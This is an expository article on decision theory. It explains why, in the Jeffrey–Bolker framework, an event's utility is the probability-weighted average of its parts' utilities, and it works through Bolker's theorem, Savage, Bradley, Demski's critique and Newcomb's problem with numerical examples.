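# The utility of an event as the weighted average of the utilities of its parts

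## What does it mean to give an event a utility, and what does the averaging rule say?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. It represents belief as probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the agent is that something is true, and desire as utility, a number for how good the agent judges it would be for something to be true. Many versions of the theory assign probabilities to states of the world outside the agent's control and utilities to the outcomes that may follow. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, that assigns both to events. Its one basic rule for utilities is that the utility of an event must equal the average of the utilities of its parts, with each part weighted by its probability given the event.

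### Events and their parts

An event here is anything that can be true or false and that an agent can think about. Philosophers usually call this a "proposition". Examples are that it will rain tomorrow, that a friend is happy, and that the agent chooses one job over another.

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that what people desire is a possible state of the world, even when they say they want a thing. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and owning a cup locked away in a safe would not satisfy that desire. Schwarz also distinguishes utility from pleasure and from welfare. An event's utility reflects everything that motivates the agent, including cravings and moral commitments, so a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save comrades may give that event a high utility. Jeffrey calls this quantity desirability. In *A note on the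 scaling of desirability*, Schwarz also gives the term "news value", which suggests a rough test of an event's utility, namely how welcome it would be to learn that the event is true.

Suppose an applicant is offered a temporary post that the employer may extend indefinitely. Let E be the event "I take the post" and A the event "the post is made permanent". The more specific events "E and A" and "E and not-A" are parts of E. Together they form a partition of E, because if E is true, exactly one of them is true. The same event has many partitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of rain, which one can divide coarsely, by whether we go to the beach, or finely, by how many millimetres fall per hour.

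The applicant has not yet decided whether to take the post. She thinks the probability that she will is 0.4, written P(E) = 0.4. She also thinks that if she takes it, the chance of its becoming permanent is one in four. This is a conditional probability, the probability of A assuming that E is true, written P(A|E). Out of 100 equally likely cases, she takes the post in 40. It becomes permanent in 10 of those 40 and does not in the other 30. So P(E and A) = 0.1 and P(E and not-A) = 0.3, while P(A|E) is 10 out of 40, or 0.25.

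The framework treats an act like any other event, except that the agent has the power to make it true, so she has a probability for her own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the uncomfortable part of the theory, since the agent seems to look at her own options from outside. The averaging rule is the same for events nobody chooses, such as a sunny day.

### The rule for two parts

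Suppose the applicant gives a utility of 80 to taking the post and having it become permanent, and 20 to taking it and having it lapse. What utility should she give to taking the post?

Adding 80 and 20 gives 100, which cannot be right, because taking the post would then be better than taking it and having it turn out well. Unlike the probabilities of incompatible events, their utilities do not add up. Schwarz gives the example of a picnic that may take place in any of several parks. If two of the parks are equally convenient, learning that the picnic will be in one of those two is no better than learning that it will be in the first. The midpoint, 50, is also wrong, because it ignores the applicant's belief that the post will probably lapse.

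The averaging rule puts that belief into the weights:

U(E) = [P(E and A)U(E and A) + P(E and not-A)U(E and not-A)] / P(E)

With her numbers, the numerator is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 + 6 = 14. Dividing by 0.4 gives U(E) = 35.

A second way of writing the rule is easier to read. Dividing P(E and A) by P(E) yields the conditional probability P(A|E), so the division can go inside the sum:

U(E) = P(A|E)U(E and A) + P(not-A|E)U(E and not-A)

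This gives 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 20 + 15, again 35.

The division applies to the whole top line and is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, the sum is 14, which is not a utility of E because its weights, 0.1 and 0.3, add to 0.4, and the weights in an average must add to one. Since 14 is below 20, it would make taking the post worse than the worse of the two ways it could go. If the applicant becomes less likely to accept the offer, so that P(E) falls to 0.04 while the odds of permanence stay the same, the undivided sum drops to 1.4, though the post is no less attractive. Schwarz gives this as the reason for conditional weights, since unconditional ones would give every very improbable event a utility near zero, and improbability alone does not make an event undesirable. The undivided sum also reacts wrongly to a change of scale. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the ranking of events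 unchanged, so U(E) should rise by 100 as well. It does under the averaging rule, from 35 to 135, but the undivided sum rises only from 14 to 54.

The number 14 is E's probability times its utility, 0.4 × 35. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) states the rule using such products. For two incompatible events, the probability of "one or the other" times its utility equals the sum of the same products for each event. In the example, both sides equal 14. Probability times utility therefore adds up across parts as probability does, and dividing the total by P(E) gives E's utility.

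### Any finite number of parts

Nothing restricts the rule to two parts. If E1, E2 and so on up to En form a partition of E, then

U(E) = P(E1|E)U(E1) + P(E2|E)U(E2) + … + P(En|E)U(En)

The applicant might care when the post becomes permanent. Suppose she thinks that, given that she takes it, the post has a 0.10 chance of becoming permanent within a year, which she values at 95, and a 0.15 chance of becoming permanent later, which she values at 70. The remaining 0.75 is the chance that the post lapses, which she still values at 20. U(E) is then 9.5 + 10.5 + 15 = 35, as before.

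The two calculations agree because the 80 in the first, the utility of "E and A", was already an average over finer parts. The post becomes permanent within a year in two fifths of the cases in which it becomes permanent at all, and 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80. "Permanent within a year" could itself be divided by salary, or by who the new manager turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which has utilities for ultimate outcomes and, separately, expected utilities for uncertain prospects. Jeffrey uses a single quantity for both, because the parts of an event may themselves be uncertain prospects. The applicant can therefore start calculating without first dividing events into worlds, which are events so specific that they settle every question.

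The averaging rule must hold for every partition of an event, which makes it more demanding than one line of arithmetic suggests. If the applicant evaluates the post by considering whether it will become permanent, and then again by considering whether she will have to move to another city, she must get the same utility both times. An agent's probabilities and utilities are coherent if together they obey the probability axioms and the averaging rule. Coherence concerns only whether the agent's own numbers fit together. If the employer has never extended a temporary post, the applicant's probability of 0.25 may be far too high, but it still fits with her utilities of 80, 20 and 35.

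### A whole lies between its parts

Because the utility of an event is a weighted average, it can't be higher than the utility of its best part or lower than that of its worst. In the applicant's case, the worse part has utility 20 and the better part has utility 80, a difference of 60. With P(A|E) = 0.25, the event's utility is 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35. As P(A|E) rises from 0 to 1, U(E) rises from 20 to 80.

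Bradley explains without algebra why an event can be no worse than the worst way it could come true and no better than the best. An event may come true in several ways, and the agent usually does not know which it will be. At worst it comes true in the way she likes least, and at best in the way she likes most. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post on the framework, gives the example of a visitor who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. The visitor should rank the prospect of going to one or the other below a sure visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above a sure visit to the Getty.

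The averaging rule can also be stated as a condition on preferences, without numbers. Decision theorists call this condition Averaging, and it is one of the assumptions of a theorem by Bolker that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences.

An event's utility must lie between the utilities of its parts, but the averaging rule also determines where. A utility of 85 for taking the post would be wrong whatever the applicant believed about permanence, because it falls outside the range from 20 to 80. A utility of 60 is within the range, but it is right only if she thinks permanence is two thirds probable, since 60 is two thirds of the way from 20 to 80. If she thinks the probability is one quarter, the utility must be 35. Her utility for the post thus depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. Schwarz does not find this surprising, because ordinary desires often rest on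 beliefs. For example, a person wants a hammer because they believe it will help them hang a picture.

### Events with probability zero

The rule does not determine a utility for E when P(E) = 0. Every part of E then has probability zero too, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero and the fraction is undefined. Bradley's version, which multiplies out the fraction, becomes 0 = 0, which is true whatever utility E is given. The second form of the rule fails at an earlier step, because P(A|E) is itself a fraction with P(E) as its denominator.

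The difficulty arises only when the event's probability is exactly zero. If the applicant gives herself one chance in a million of taking the post, the 10 and 30 cases out of 100 shrink in proportion, the conditional weights remain 0.25 and 0.75, and U(E) is still 35. Jeffrey's theory leaves zero-probability events out of the preference ranking, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as a merit, arguing that a theory should not force an agent to rank things she is certain cannot happen. If one part has probability zero but E does not, that part drops out of the sum. An applicant who is sure that the post will lapse values taking it at 20, and needs no view on how good permanence would have been.

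### From Jeffrey's book to Demski's post

The averaging rule comes from Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its fifth chapter explains how to compute desirabilities, states axioms for probability and desirability together, and then treats preference as preference between items of news. Philosophers have worked with the framework since.

Abram Demski brought the framework to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in a 2020 post called *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. More than forty later posts and comments link to it, some as late as 2025. Demski argued against a view he called reductive utility, in which an agent has a utility for every complete physical configuration of the universe and calculates the utility of anything less specific from those. He replied that beliefs are about whatever an agent can think about, with tables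 and chairs treated no differently from quarks, and that an agent needs to evaluate only events. He found it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. One reviewer complained that the post never gave a precise definition of the framework.

Demski's post did include the averaging rule. On the reductive picture, the utility of an event is defined as the weighted average of the utilities of the worlds inside it, so the two sides of the equation are always equal. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent has a utility for E and also has utilities for "E and A" and "E and not-A", and Demski wrote that neither side of the equation defines the other. The equation is then a requirement that an agent can fail to meet. For example, the applicant might feel, on reflection, that taking the job is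 worth 60, while keeping her utilities of 80 and 20 and her probability of one in four.

A reader of the post asked Demski what goes wrong for an agent when the two sides of the equation differ, if neither side defines the other. The reader also asked what happens when the agent is wrong about the probabilities, like a roulette player who has put a chip on one number and thinks it is on another.

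## Does the rule follow from something more basic, or is it imposed?

The averaging rule is a theorem if the agent has a utility for every world and calculates all her other utilities from those. She can then break it only by miscalculating. If her utilities for events aren't derived from anything more basic, the rule is a requirement that she may fail to meet. Bolker proved that the rule follows from certain conditions on preference that involve no numbers. But those conditions are also requirements, and the usual explanation of one of them presupposes the rule.

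### Deriving the rule from worlds

Suppose that every world w has a probability P(w) and a utility u(w). The utility of an event is then, by definition, the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

U(E) = [the sum of P(w)u(w) over all worlds w in E] / P(E)

Each world in E belongs to exactly one of "E and A" and "E and not-A", so the sum splits into two sums. By the same definition, the sum over the worlds in "E and A" equals P(E and A)U(E and A), and the sum over the remaining worlds equals P(E and not-A)U(E and not-A). Substituting these products for the two sums gives the averaging rule. Probability theorists call this result the law of total expectation.

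The job applicant's products of probability and utility, for example, add up to 14 whether or not she first groups the ways the post could become permanent, because grouping the terms of a sum does not change the total. If she calculated her utilities this way and got 60 for taking the post, she would have made an arithmetic mistake.

### Starting from events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski rejected this derivation as an account of what utilities are, because he thought neither side of the equation defines the other. The applicant may have formed her view of the post by talking to people who work there, and her views of permanence and of lapsing by thinking about her finances. Her three judgements would then be separate, and they might not fit together. Similarly, someone who estimates the chance of rain and the chance of no rain on separate occasions may find that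 the two estimates add up to 1.2.

One of Demski's reasons for starting from events is that an agent who evaluates events can care about beauty or consciousness directly. If she evaluates worlds instead, and a world is a complete arrangement of particles, her utility function must include some way of detecting beauty and consciousness in that arrangement. Demski also pointed out that there may be no worlds to evaluate, since perhaps any event, however detailed, can be made more specific.

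Savage listed a refreshing swim with friends among the consequences that an agent might value in their own right. The philosopher John Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replied that a swimmer may get cramp, so the utility of the swim depends on how probable cramp is. A swimmer with cramp may drown, so the utility of swimming and getting cramp depends on the probability of drowning, and so on. In practice one can usually stop somewhere. Broome doubted that there is a stopping point in principle, though he allowed that complete worlds are plausible candidates.

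A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that it is a mistake to tie an agent's utilities to her current theory of physics, because she would have to rebuild them whenever that theory changed. He thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered at best a hint of a solution, since Demski had not explained what language the agent uses to describe events or how her utilities change as she learns. This seems right, because an agent who starts from events doesn't have to evaluate worlds, but she still needs some way to assign utilities to events. She can use the averaging rule only to check whether those utilities are consistent.

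### Utility as a ratio of two quantities

The rule looks less arbitrary in Bradley's version, in which an event's probability times its utility is additive over incompatible events, just as probability is. If V(E) denotes this product, P(E)U(E), the averaging rule amounts to the claim that utility is the ratio V/P of two additive quantities.

Utility averages for the same reason density does. The mass of a block is the sum of the masses of its pieces, and its volume is the sum of their volumes. Since density is mass divided by volume, the block's density is the average of the pieces' densities, weighted by volume. Likewise, utility is V divided by P, and both V and P add. Unlike mass, V can be negative, since an event may have negative utility. Mathematicians call an additive quantity that can be negative a signed measure.

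Writing the rule in terms of V also shows why the rule for two parts guarantees it for any finite number. If E has the parts E1, E2 and E3, then V(E) is V(E1) plus V(E2 or E3), and V(E2 or E3) is V(E2) plus V(E3). The order of splitting makes no difference, so every finite partition of E gives the same utility.

How much this supports the rule again depends on the starting point. If there are worlds with utilities, V(E) is the amount that the worlds in E contribute to the agent's overall expected utility, and we would expect such contributions to add. If there are only events, V has no such meaning. Broome described it as a convenient construction. We can weigh a piece of metal without knowing its density, but we cannot find V(E) without already having P(E) and U(E). The additivity of V is then the averaging rule in another form, so it is not a separate reason to accept the rule.

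### Bolker's theorem

One could adopt the rule as an axiom alongside the axioms of probability. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed this and asked what was gained by using Bolker's longer list of assumptions. Many decision theorists would answer that preferences are more basic than probabilities and utilities, which are a numerical description of the pattern in an agent's preferences. A representation theorem states conditions under which preferences have such a description. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this view of preferences orthodox, attributes it to both Savage and Jeffrey, and argues that giving it up has advantages.

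*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) states and interprets a theorem of this kind for Jeffrey's theory. In the theorem, an agent ranks all the events in a collection except contradictions. The collection contains the negation of each of its events and, for any two of them, the event "one or the other". Bolker assumed that the collection is "atomless", meaning that every event in it divides into more specific events, and "complete", meaning that for any set of incompatible events in it, however large, it also contains the event that one of them is true.

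Three of the theorem's four conditions on preference are ordering, averaging and continuity. Ordering requires that for any two events, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Averaging requires that if A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Suppose a sequence of ever larger or ever smaller events approaches a limit. If she prefers some event to the limit, she must also prefer it to every event sufficiently late in the sequence. If she prefers the limit to some event, she must also prefer every event sufficiently late in the sequence to that event.

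The fourth condition, impartiality, is a requirement on a test for equal probability. Suppose that the applicant's employer may send her to one of several cities. She is indifferent between Leeds and York, giving each a utility of 50, and prefers London, with a utility of 90. We can find out which of Leeds and York she thinks more probable by asking whether she would rather learn "Leeds or London" or "York or London". If Leeds and York are equally probable, London makes up the same share of both events and she will be indifferent between them. If instead Leeds and London each have a probability of 0.1 and York has 0.3, "Leeds or London" has a utility of (5 + 9)/0.2 = 70 and "York or London" has a utility of (15 + 9)/0.4 = 60. She prefers "Leeds or London" because Leeds is less probable than York, so London makes up a larger share of the event.

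The test should not depend on the choice of London. Suppose Hull replaces London, with a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.1. "Leeds or Hull" then has a utility of 30 and "York or Hull" has a utility of 40. The preference has reversed because York now dilutes bad news, but the test still shows that York is more probable. Impartiality requires that if the test shows two events to be equally probable with one choice of third event, it does so with every other choice.

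If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a probability P and an additive quantity V such that she ranks events by V/P. Defining U as V/P gives the averaging rule, because both V and P add up over incompatible events. P and V are not unique, and the same preferences are usually compatible with more than one set of probabilities.

### What impartiality adds

Averaging alone guarantees that a whole lies between its parts, but does not give the parts fixed weights. Bolker explained this gap in his notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*. He considered a function of an event A and a utility level x, and named it after Jeffrey. For an agent who obeys the weighted-average rule, the function is xP(A) − V(A), where P(A) is the event's probability and V(A) is that probability times the event's utility. For the event that the applicant takes the post, this is 0.4x −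 14, which is negative when x is below 35 and zero at 35, the event's utility.

Bolker then dropped the assumption that the function has this form. He required only that it increase with x and that, for each x, its values for incompatible events add up to its value for their union. If an event's utility is defined as the value of x at which the function equals zero, the resulting ranking always satisfies Averaging, and every ranking that satisfies Averaging arises in this way. Impartiality holds exactly when the function can be written as xP(A) − V(A) for some P and V.

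A cautious applicant shows what an agent without impartiality might be like. Suppose that she evaluates an event by finding the level at which the possible gains above it balance the possible losses below it, but counts the losses double. For the post, this means finding the x at which 2 × 0.3 × (x − 20) equals 0.1 × (80 − x), which is about 28.6. That figure lies between 20 and 80, and her ranking satisfies Averaging throughout. It does not satisfy impartiality. Consider two incompatible events:

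- A has a probability of 0.2, and she values every way it could come true at 50.
- B comes true either in a way she values at 20, with probability 0.1, or in a way she values at 80, with probability 0.2. By her method, she values B at 50 too.

The test for equal probability gives conflicting results for A and B. When each is combined with a third event of utility 80 and probability 0.2, both combinations have a utility of 60, so A and B appear to be equally probable. When the third event instead has utility 20 and probability 0.2, the combination with A has a utility of 30 and the combination with B has a utility of 35, so A and B appear not to be equally probable. Therefore, no choice of probabilities and utilities makes her ranking fit the averaging rule. Her preferences are still orderly, and they are consistent with the idea that a whole lies between its parts.

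In his notes, Bolker wrote that impartiality is "like the parallel postulate". Euclid's other postulates do not imply the parallel postulate, and geometers who dropped it discovered other consistent geometries. Bolker suggested that decision theorists might likewise explore alternatives to impartiality, and asked how much of the theory would still hold under weaker assumptions. He also called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". In other theories, bets are used to measure how probable an agent thinks an event is. Bolker's theorem uses impartiality instead of bets.

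### How compelling are the conditions?

Few people dispute that a rational agent's ordering must be transitive, but it is less clear that she must be able to compare any two events. Bradley also assumes that she can, but says that, strictly speaking, this is not a principle of rationality. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reads such assumptions more leniently, which makes this one much easier to accept. On his reading, the agent need not have a complete ranking or think about endlessly divisible events, as long as her preferences can be extended to a full set that meets the conditions.

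Averaging is the most plausible of the four, since an event can come true only by way of one of its parts. It also requires less than the independence axiom that most other theories use. Independence implies, among other things, that a lottery between two prospects ranks between them, whatever its odds. As Broome points out, an agent who satisfies Averaging has to consider only the odds she actually believes. She need not rank a fifty-fifty lottery between two events if she thinks one is nine times as probable as the other.

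Impartiality is the weak point of the derivation. Broome asked why "Leeds or London" and "York or London" should be equally good exactly when Leeds and York are equally probable. The only reason he could give was that the utility of each combination is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities, which is the rule the theorem is supposed to derive. Broome found this unsatisfactory, and Bradley makes the same criticism. Both add that Savage's theory has an equivalent problem. In that theory, two events are equally probable if the agent doesn't mind which one a prize depends on, and the explanation of why this test works also relies on expected utility.

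Impartiality has some support that doesn't depend on averages. If the applicant is indifferent between Leeds and York, the only thing about them that can matter in a mixture is their probability, which should not change with the rest of the mixture. The cautious applicant would reject this argument, because she thinks a certain 50 and a 50 that balances 20 against 80 affect a mixture differently depending on whether the rest of it is good or bad. The argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that an event's utility and probability are all that matter when it becomes part of a larger event.

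The theorem is also of limited help with the applicant who values taking the post at 60 when she values permanence at 80 and lapsing at 20. Her preferences satisfy Averaging. Someone who knew only her three utilities would infer that she thinks permanence has a probability of two thirds, and would see no conflict. The conflict appears only because she separately believes the probability is one quarter. Representation theorems leave such beliefs out, since they infer probabilities from preferences. Joyce objects to this approach because he thinks the laws of rational belief do not reduce to the laws of rational desire. If he is right, an agent has beliefs as well as preferences, the averaging rule governs how they fit together, and no set of conditions on preferences alone can fully capture the rule.

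### Savage's theory and a compromise with it

Savage also derived probabilities and utilities from preferences, but in his theory the preferences are between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its consequences, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state. The utility of a consequence does not depend on probabilities.

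Savage's agent must rank every act that one can construct by assigning consequences to states, including acts that she considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act leading to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien invasion if it does not. In Broome's example, tomorrow's weather depends on the toss of a coin. To rank these acts, the agent has to imagine that the world works differently from how she thinks it does. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it never requires this. Later authors have weakened Savage's requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley obtained a similar result without the full range of acts by adding structure to the set of prospects. Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result while assuming only two acts that each have the same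 consequence in every state.

Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, combined Savage's theory with Jeffrey's. They kept Savage's states and consequences but held one act fixed, so that each state determines which consequence the agent gets. The agent then ranks events, as in Jeffrey's theory. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, and the only consequences that matter to her are acceptance, rejection and a request for revision. She may still hope that the editor will be Alice rather than Bob, if she thinks Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

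Samet and Schmeidler listed seven conditions on Eve's ranking and proved that her ranking meets them exactly when she ranks each event by the expected utility of the consequences given that event. Two of the conditions correspond to Bolker's Averaging and impartiality. Another, which has no counterpart in Bolker's theorem, requires that once Eve knows the consequence, further information doesn't affect how good the news is, so "the paper is accepted" and "the paper is accepted and Alice handles it" have the same utility. The averaging rule then follows as it does in the derivation from worlds, except that the basic utilities are those of a finite list of consequences.

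Savage had to assume he knew which consequences mattered to the agent, but Samet and Schmeidler could recover them from her ranking of events by looking for the largest events whose parts she considers equally good. "Alice handles the paper" is not one of these, since Eve prefers "Alice handles the paper and accepts it" to "Alice handles the paper and rejects it".

Samet and Schmeidler's model also casts doubt on Broome's argument that if every event divides further, no event can have a utility that is independent of the agent's beliefs. The parts of an event may all have the same utility. In one of their examples, the states are the points between 0 and 1, and the utility is 0 in the first third, one half in the second and 1 in the last. Every stretch of points divides into shorter ones, and the ranking meets Bolker's conditions, provided that one ignores events of probability zero. Yet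 the last third has a utility of 1 however probability is distributed within it. Whether an agent has ultimate consequences therefore depends on what she cares about, and the endless divisibility of events does not settle it.

### Bradley's conditional prospects

Bradley instead enlarged the set of things that the agent ranks. His agent has preferences about both events and conditional prospects, such as the prospect that the trip to the seaside will be cancelled if it rains. One can think of an act in Savage's theory as a bundle of conditional prospects, with one consequence if the first state holds, another if the second holds, and so on.

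Suppose an employer offers an applicant a contract that makes her job permanent if demand is high and ends it if demand is low. She thinks high and low demand are equally likely, and assigns a utility of 80 to high demand with a permanent job and 20 to low demand with the job ending. In Bradley's theory, the contract has a utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. The weights are the probabilities of the contract's conditions, as in Savage's theory. For an ordinary event, the weights are the probabilities of its parts given the event, as in Jeffrey's theory. Bradley concluded that the two theories do not compete, because both are special cases of a single theory, each limited to a particular kind of prospect.

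He also derived the averaging rule from the formula for conditional prospects. He began with the weaker idea that the value of any prospect lies between the values of the ways it could come true. When he added the formula and two technical assumptions, the averaging rule followed, along with the laws of probability. His further theorem about preferences fixes the agent's probabilities uniquely. He says that justifying his assumptions relies little on expected utility, unlike justifying Bolker's impartiality assumption or its equivalent in Savage.

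One of the technical assumptions is very strong. It requires that for any two events there be some further circumstance that would make the first exactly as good or bad as the second. Joyce rejects an assumption of this type in Peter Fishburn's work. He says nothing could make an asteroid destroying all life on earth within five minutes as welcome as a thousand years of peace and prosperity. He prefers to build on Bolker's theorem, which does not need the assumption. Bradley acknowledges that the assumption is strong, but regards it as a convenience that makes the result easier to prove without determining what the result is. His approach avoids the circularity in the case for impartiality, but it has to assume a range of preferences that no one is likely to have.

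### Converting one framework into another

By the derivation above, an agent with utilities for worlds has coherent utilities for events. Within limits, a coherent agent who has only evaluated events can also be described as if she had started from states. A theorem by the mathematician Marshall Stone allows one to treat any collection of events of the kind Bolker considered as a collection of sets of points. Samet and Schmeidler treat these points as states and define the utility of a state as the rate at which V changes with P. The utility of an event is then the expected utility of the states in it.

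This description does not show that she has a utility function on worlds in the sense that Demski objected to. The points are a mathematical construction, and she may be unable to think about any of them. If every event can be divided further, each single point has probability zero, so changing its utility does not affect the utility of any event she evaluates. The description also works only for agents who already obey the averaging rule, so it gives no reason to obey the rule.

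Moving between Jeffrey's theory and Savage's is harder. Samet and Schmeidler point out that the utilities they recover from Jeffrey's theory belong to states, whereas Savage's belong to consequences. They also note that Jeffrey's theory has neither consequences nor acts in Savage's sense. Holding one of Savage's acts fixed yields a ranking of events, but this ranking does not determine how the agent would rank all of Savage's other acts, many of which she may consider impossible. Bradley's theory covers preferences over both events and acts, provided the agent also has preferences about conditional prospects.

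The two theories can still weight states differently when they evaluate the same act. Savage weights each state by its probability, while Jeffrey weights it by its probability given that the agent performs the act. These weights are equal unless she regards her choice as evidence about which state holds, in which case the theories may give the act different utilities.

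## Which probabilities should weigh the parts?

The averaging rule weights each part of an event by its probability given that event. When the event is an act, a simpler option is to use unconditional probabilities, as Savage did. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella could weight rain and no rain by how probable she thinks each is, without asking how probable each is given that she takes the umbrella. These weights add up to one, so they do not push the utility of an improbable act towards zero, as the weights 0.1 and 0.3 did in the job applicant's case. But they can give badly wrong results when the act affects which part comes true.

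### Paying for protection

Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* contains an example about a driver who has just parked in a rough neighbourhood. A man offers to protect the car for 10 dollars, and the driver knows that people who refuse tend to come back to a smashed windscreen. Suppose that a new windscreen costs 400 dollars, that the probability of damage is 0.05 if the driver pays and 0.9 if he refuses, and that his utilities match the money he loses. With conditional weights, the two acts have these utilities:

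U(pay) = 0.05 × (−410) + 0.95 × (−10) = −20.5 − 9.5 = −30

U(refuse) = 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × 0 = −360

He should pay. Now suppose he uses a single probability of damage, q, for both acts. Paying then has a utility of −10 − 400q and refusing has a utility of −400q, so refusing is better by 10 whatever q is. For example, if he thinks he is as likely to pay as to refuse, q is 0.475 and the utilities are −200 and −190. The only reason to pay is that paying changes the probability of damage, and using a single q leaves out that change.

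The driver who uses q in effect argues that refusing leaves him 10 dollars better off whether or not the windscreen breaks. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass his exam or fail it. He concludes that he should not study, but overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

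Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* (2015) retells Jeffrey's example of a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. War has a utility of −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them, so disarming dominates. But an advocate of deterrence may think that the probability of war is 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming a utility of −10 and disarming a utility of −30. Someone with the same utilities who thinks that arming has no bearing on the probability of war will prefer to disarm. Weighting the utilities by probabilities conditional on each choice includes this disagreement about how war depends on arms in the calculation.

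Savage knew of the problem and required the states in a decision to be independent of the acts. Jeffrey worried that agents might not always find such states. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, adds that Savage's framework has no good way to express the requirement, at least if independence is a matter of probability, because Savage's agent assigns probabilities to states but not to her own acts.

### Why the choice of partition makes no difference

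An event must have the same utility however the agent divides it, and conditional weights guarantee this. Suppose she can divide E by a question with possible answers X1 to Xn or by another with possible answers Y1 to Ym. If she starts with the first question, U(E) is the sum of the terms P(Xi|E)U(E and Xi).

Each "E and Xi" is itself an event, so the averaging rule applies to it too. Its utility is the sum of the terms P(Yj|E and Xi)U(E and Xi and Yj). Substituting this into the first sum gives every combination of answers the weight

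P(Xi|E) × P(Yj|E and Xi) = [P(E and Xi)/P(E)] × [P(E and Xi and Yj)/P(E and Xi)]

P(E and Xi) cancels, leaving P(E and Xi and Yj)/P(E), which equals P(Xi and Yj|E). So U(E) is the sum, over all combinations of Xi and Yj, of P(Xi and Yj|E)U(E and Xi and Yj). This expression is symmetric in the two questions, so she would have reached it by starting with the second question too, and both partitions give the same U(E).

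The cancellation fails if she uses the unconditional P(Xi) instead of P(Xi|E) in the first step and doesn't change the second. A combination then has the weight P(Xi) × P(Yj|E and Xi) if she starts with the first question, and P(Yj) × P(Xi|E and Yj) if she starts with the second. These products are generally different, so the utility she calculates can depend on which question she asks first.

### When unconditional weights are enough

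Textbooks often define an act's expected utility with unconditional weights, and for many decisions this is harmless. In *Risk*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz derives the usual formula from Jeffrey's rule. Suppose that act A leads to outcome O1 in state S1 and to outcome O2 in state S2. If we describe the outcomes in enough detail, they are incompatible, and the averaging rule gives

U(O1 or O2) = P(O1|O1 or O2)U(O1) + P(O2|O1 or O2)U(O2)

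The agent is certain that "O1 or O2" is true exactly when she does A, so the left side is U(A). She is also certain that if she does A, O1 comes about exactly when S1 holds. The weight on O1 is therefore P(S1|A), and by the same reasoning the weight on O2 is P(S2|A). If the states are independent of the act, P(S1|A) = P(S1) and P(S2|A) = P(S2), so

U(A) = P(S1)U(O1) + P(S2)U(O2)

In Titelbaum's umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home has a utility of −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The weighted average is therefore −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it. Conditional weights give the same figures, because taking an umbrella is not evidence of rain.

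Schwarz notes that the derivation turns "maximise expected utility" into the apparently innocuous advice to choose an act that you want at least as much as any alternative. He says he will later challenge both that advice and the derivation. The derivation's step about independence is questionable because an act can be evidence about a state it does not influence. If "independent" means that the act has no influence on the state, P(S1|A) need not equal P(S1).

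### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One contains 1,000 dollars, and the other is closed and contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the predictor guessed that she would take that box alone. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility equals money.

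She could divide each act into parts according to what is in the closed box. If p is her unconditional probability that the box contains the million, taking one box has a utility of 1,000,000p and taking both has a utility of 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

She could also divide each act by whether the prediction is correct, which has an unconditional probability of 0.99. If she takes one box, she gets 1,000,000 when the prediction is correct and nothing when it is not, for a utility of 990,000. If she takes both, she gets 1,000 when the prediction is correct and 1,001,000 when it is not, for a utility of 990 + 10,010 = 11,000. Taking one box is now far better.

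The conflict disappears when each part is weighted by its probability given the act. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. Dividing by the content of the box gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one box and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 for both. Dividing by whether the prediction is correct gives the same figures, since the probability of a correct prediction is 0.99 given either act.

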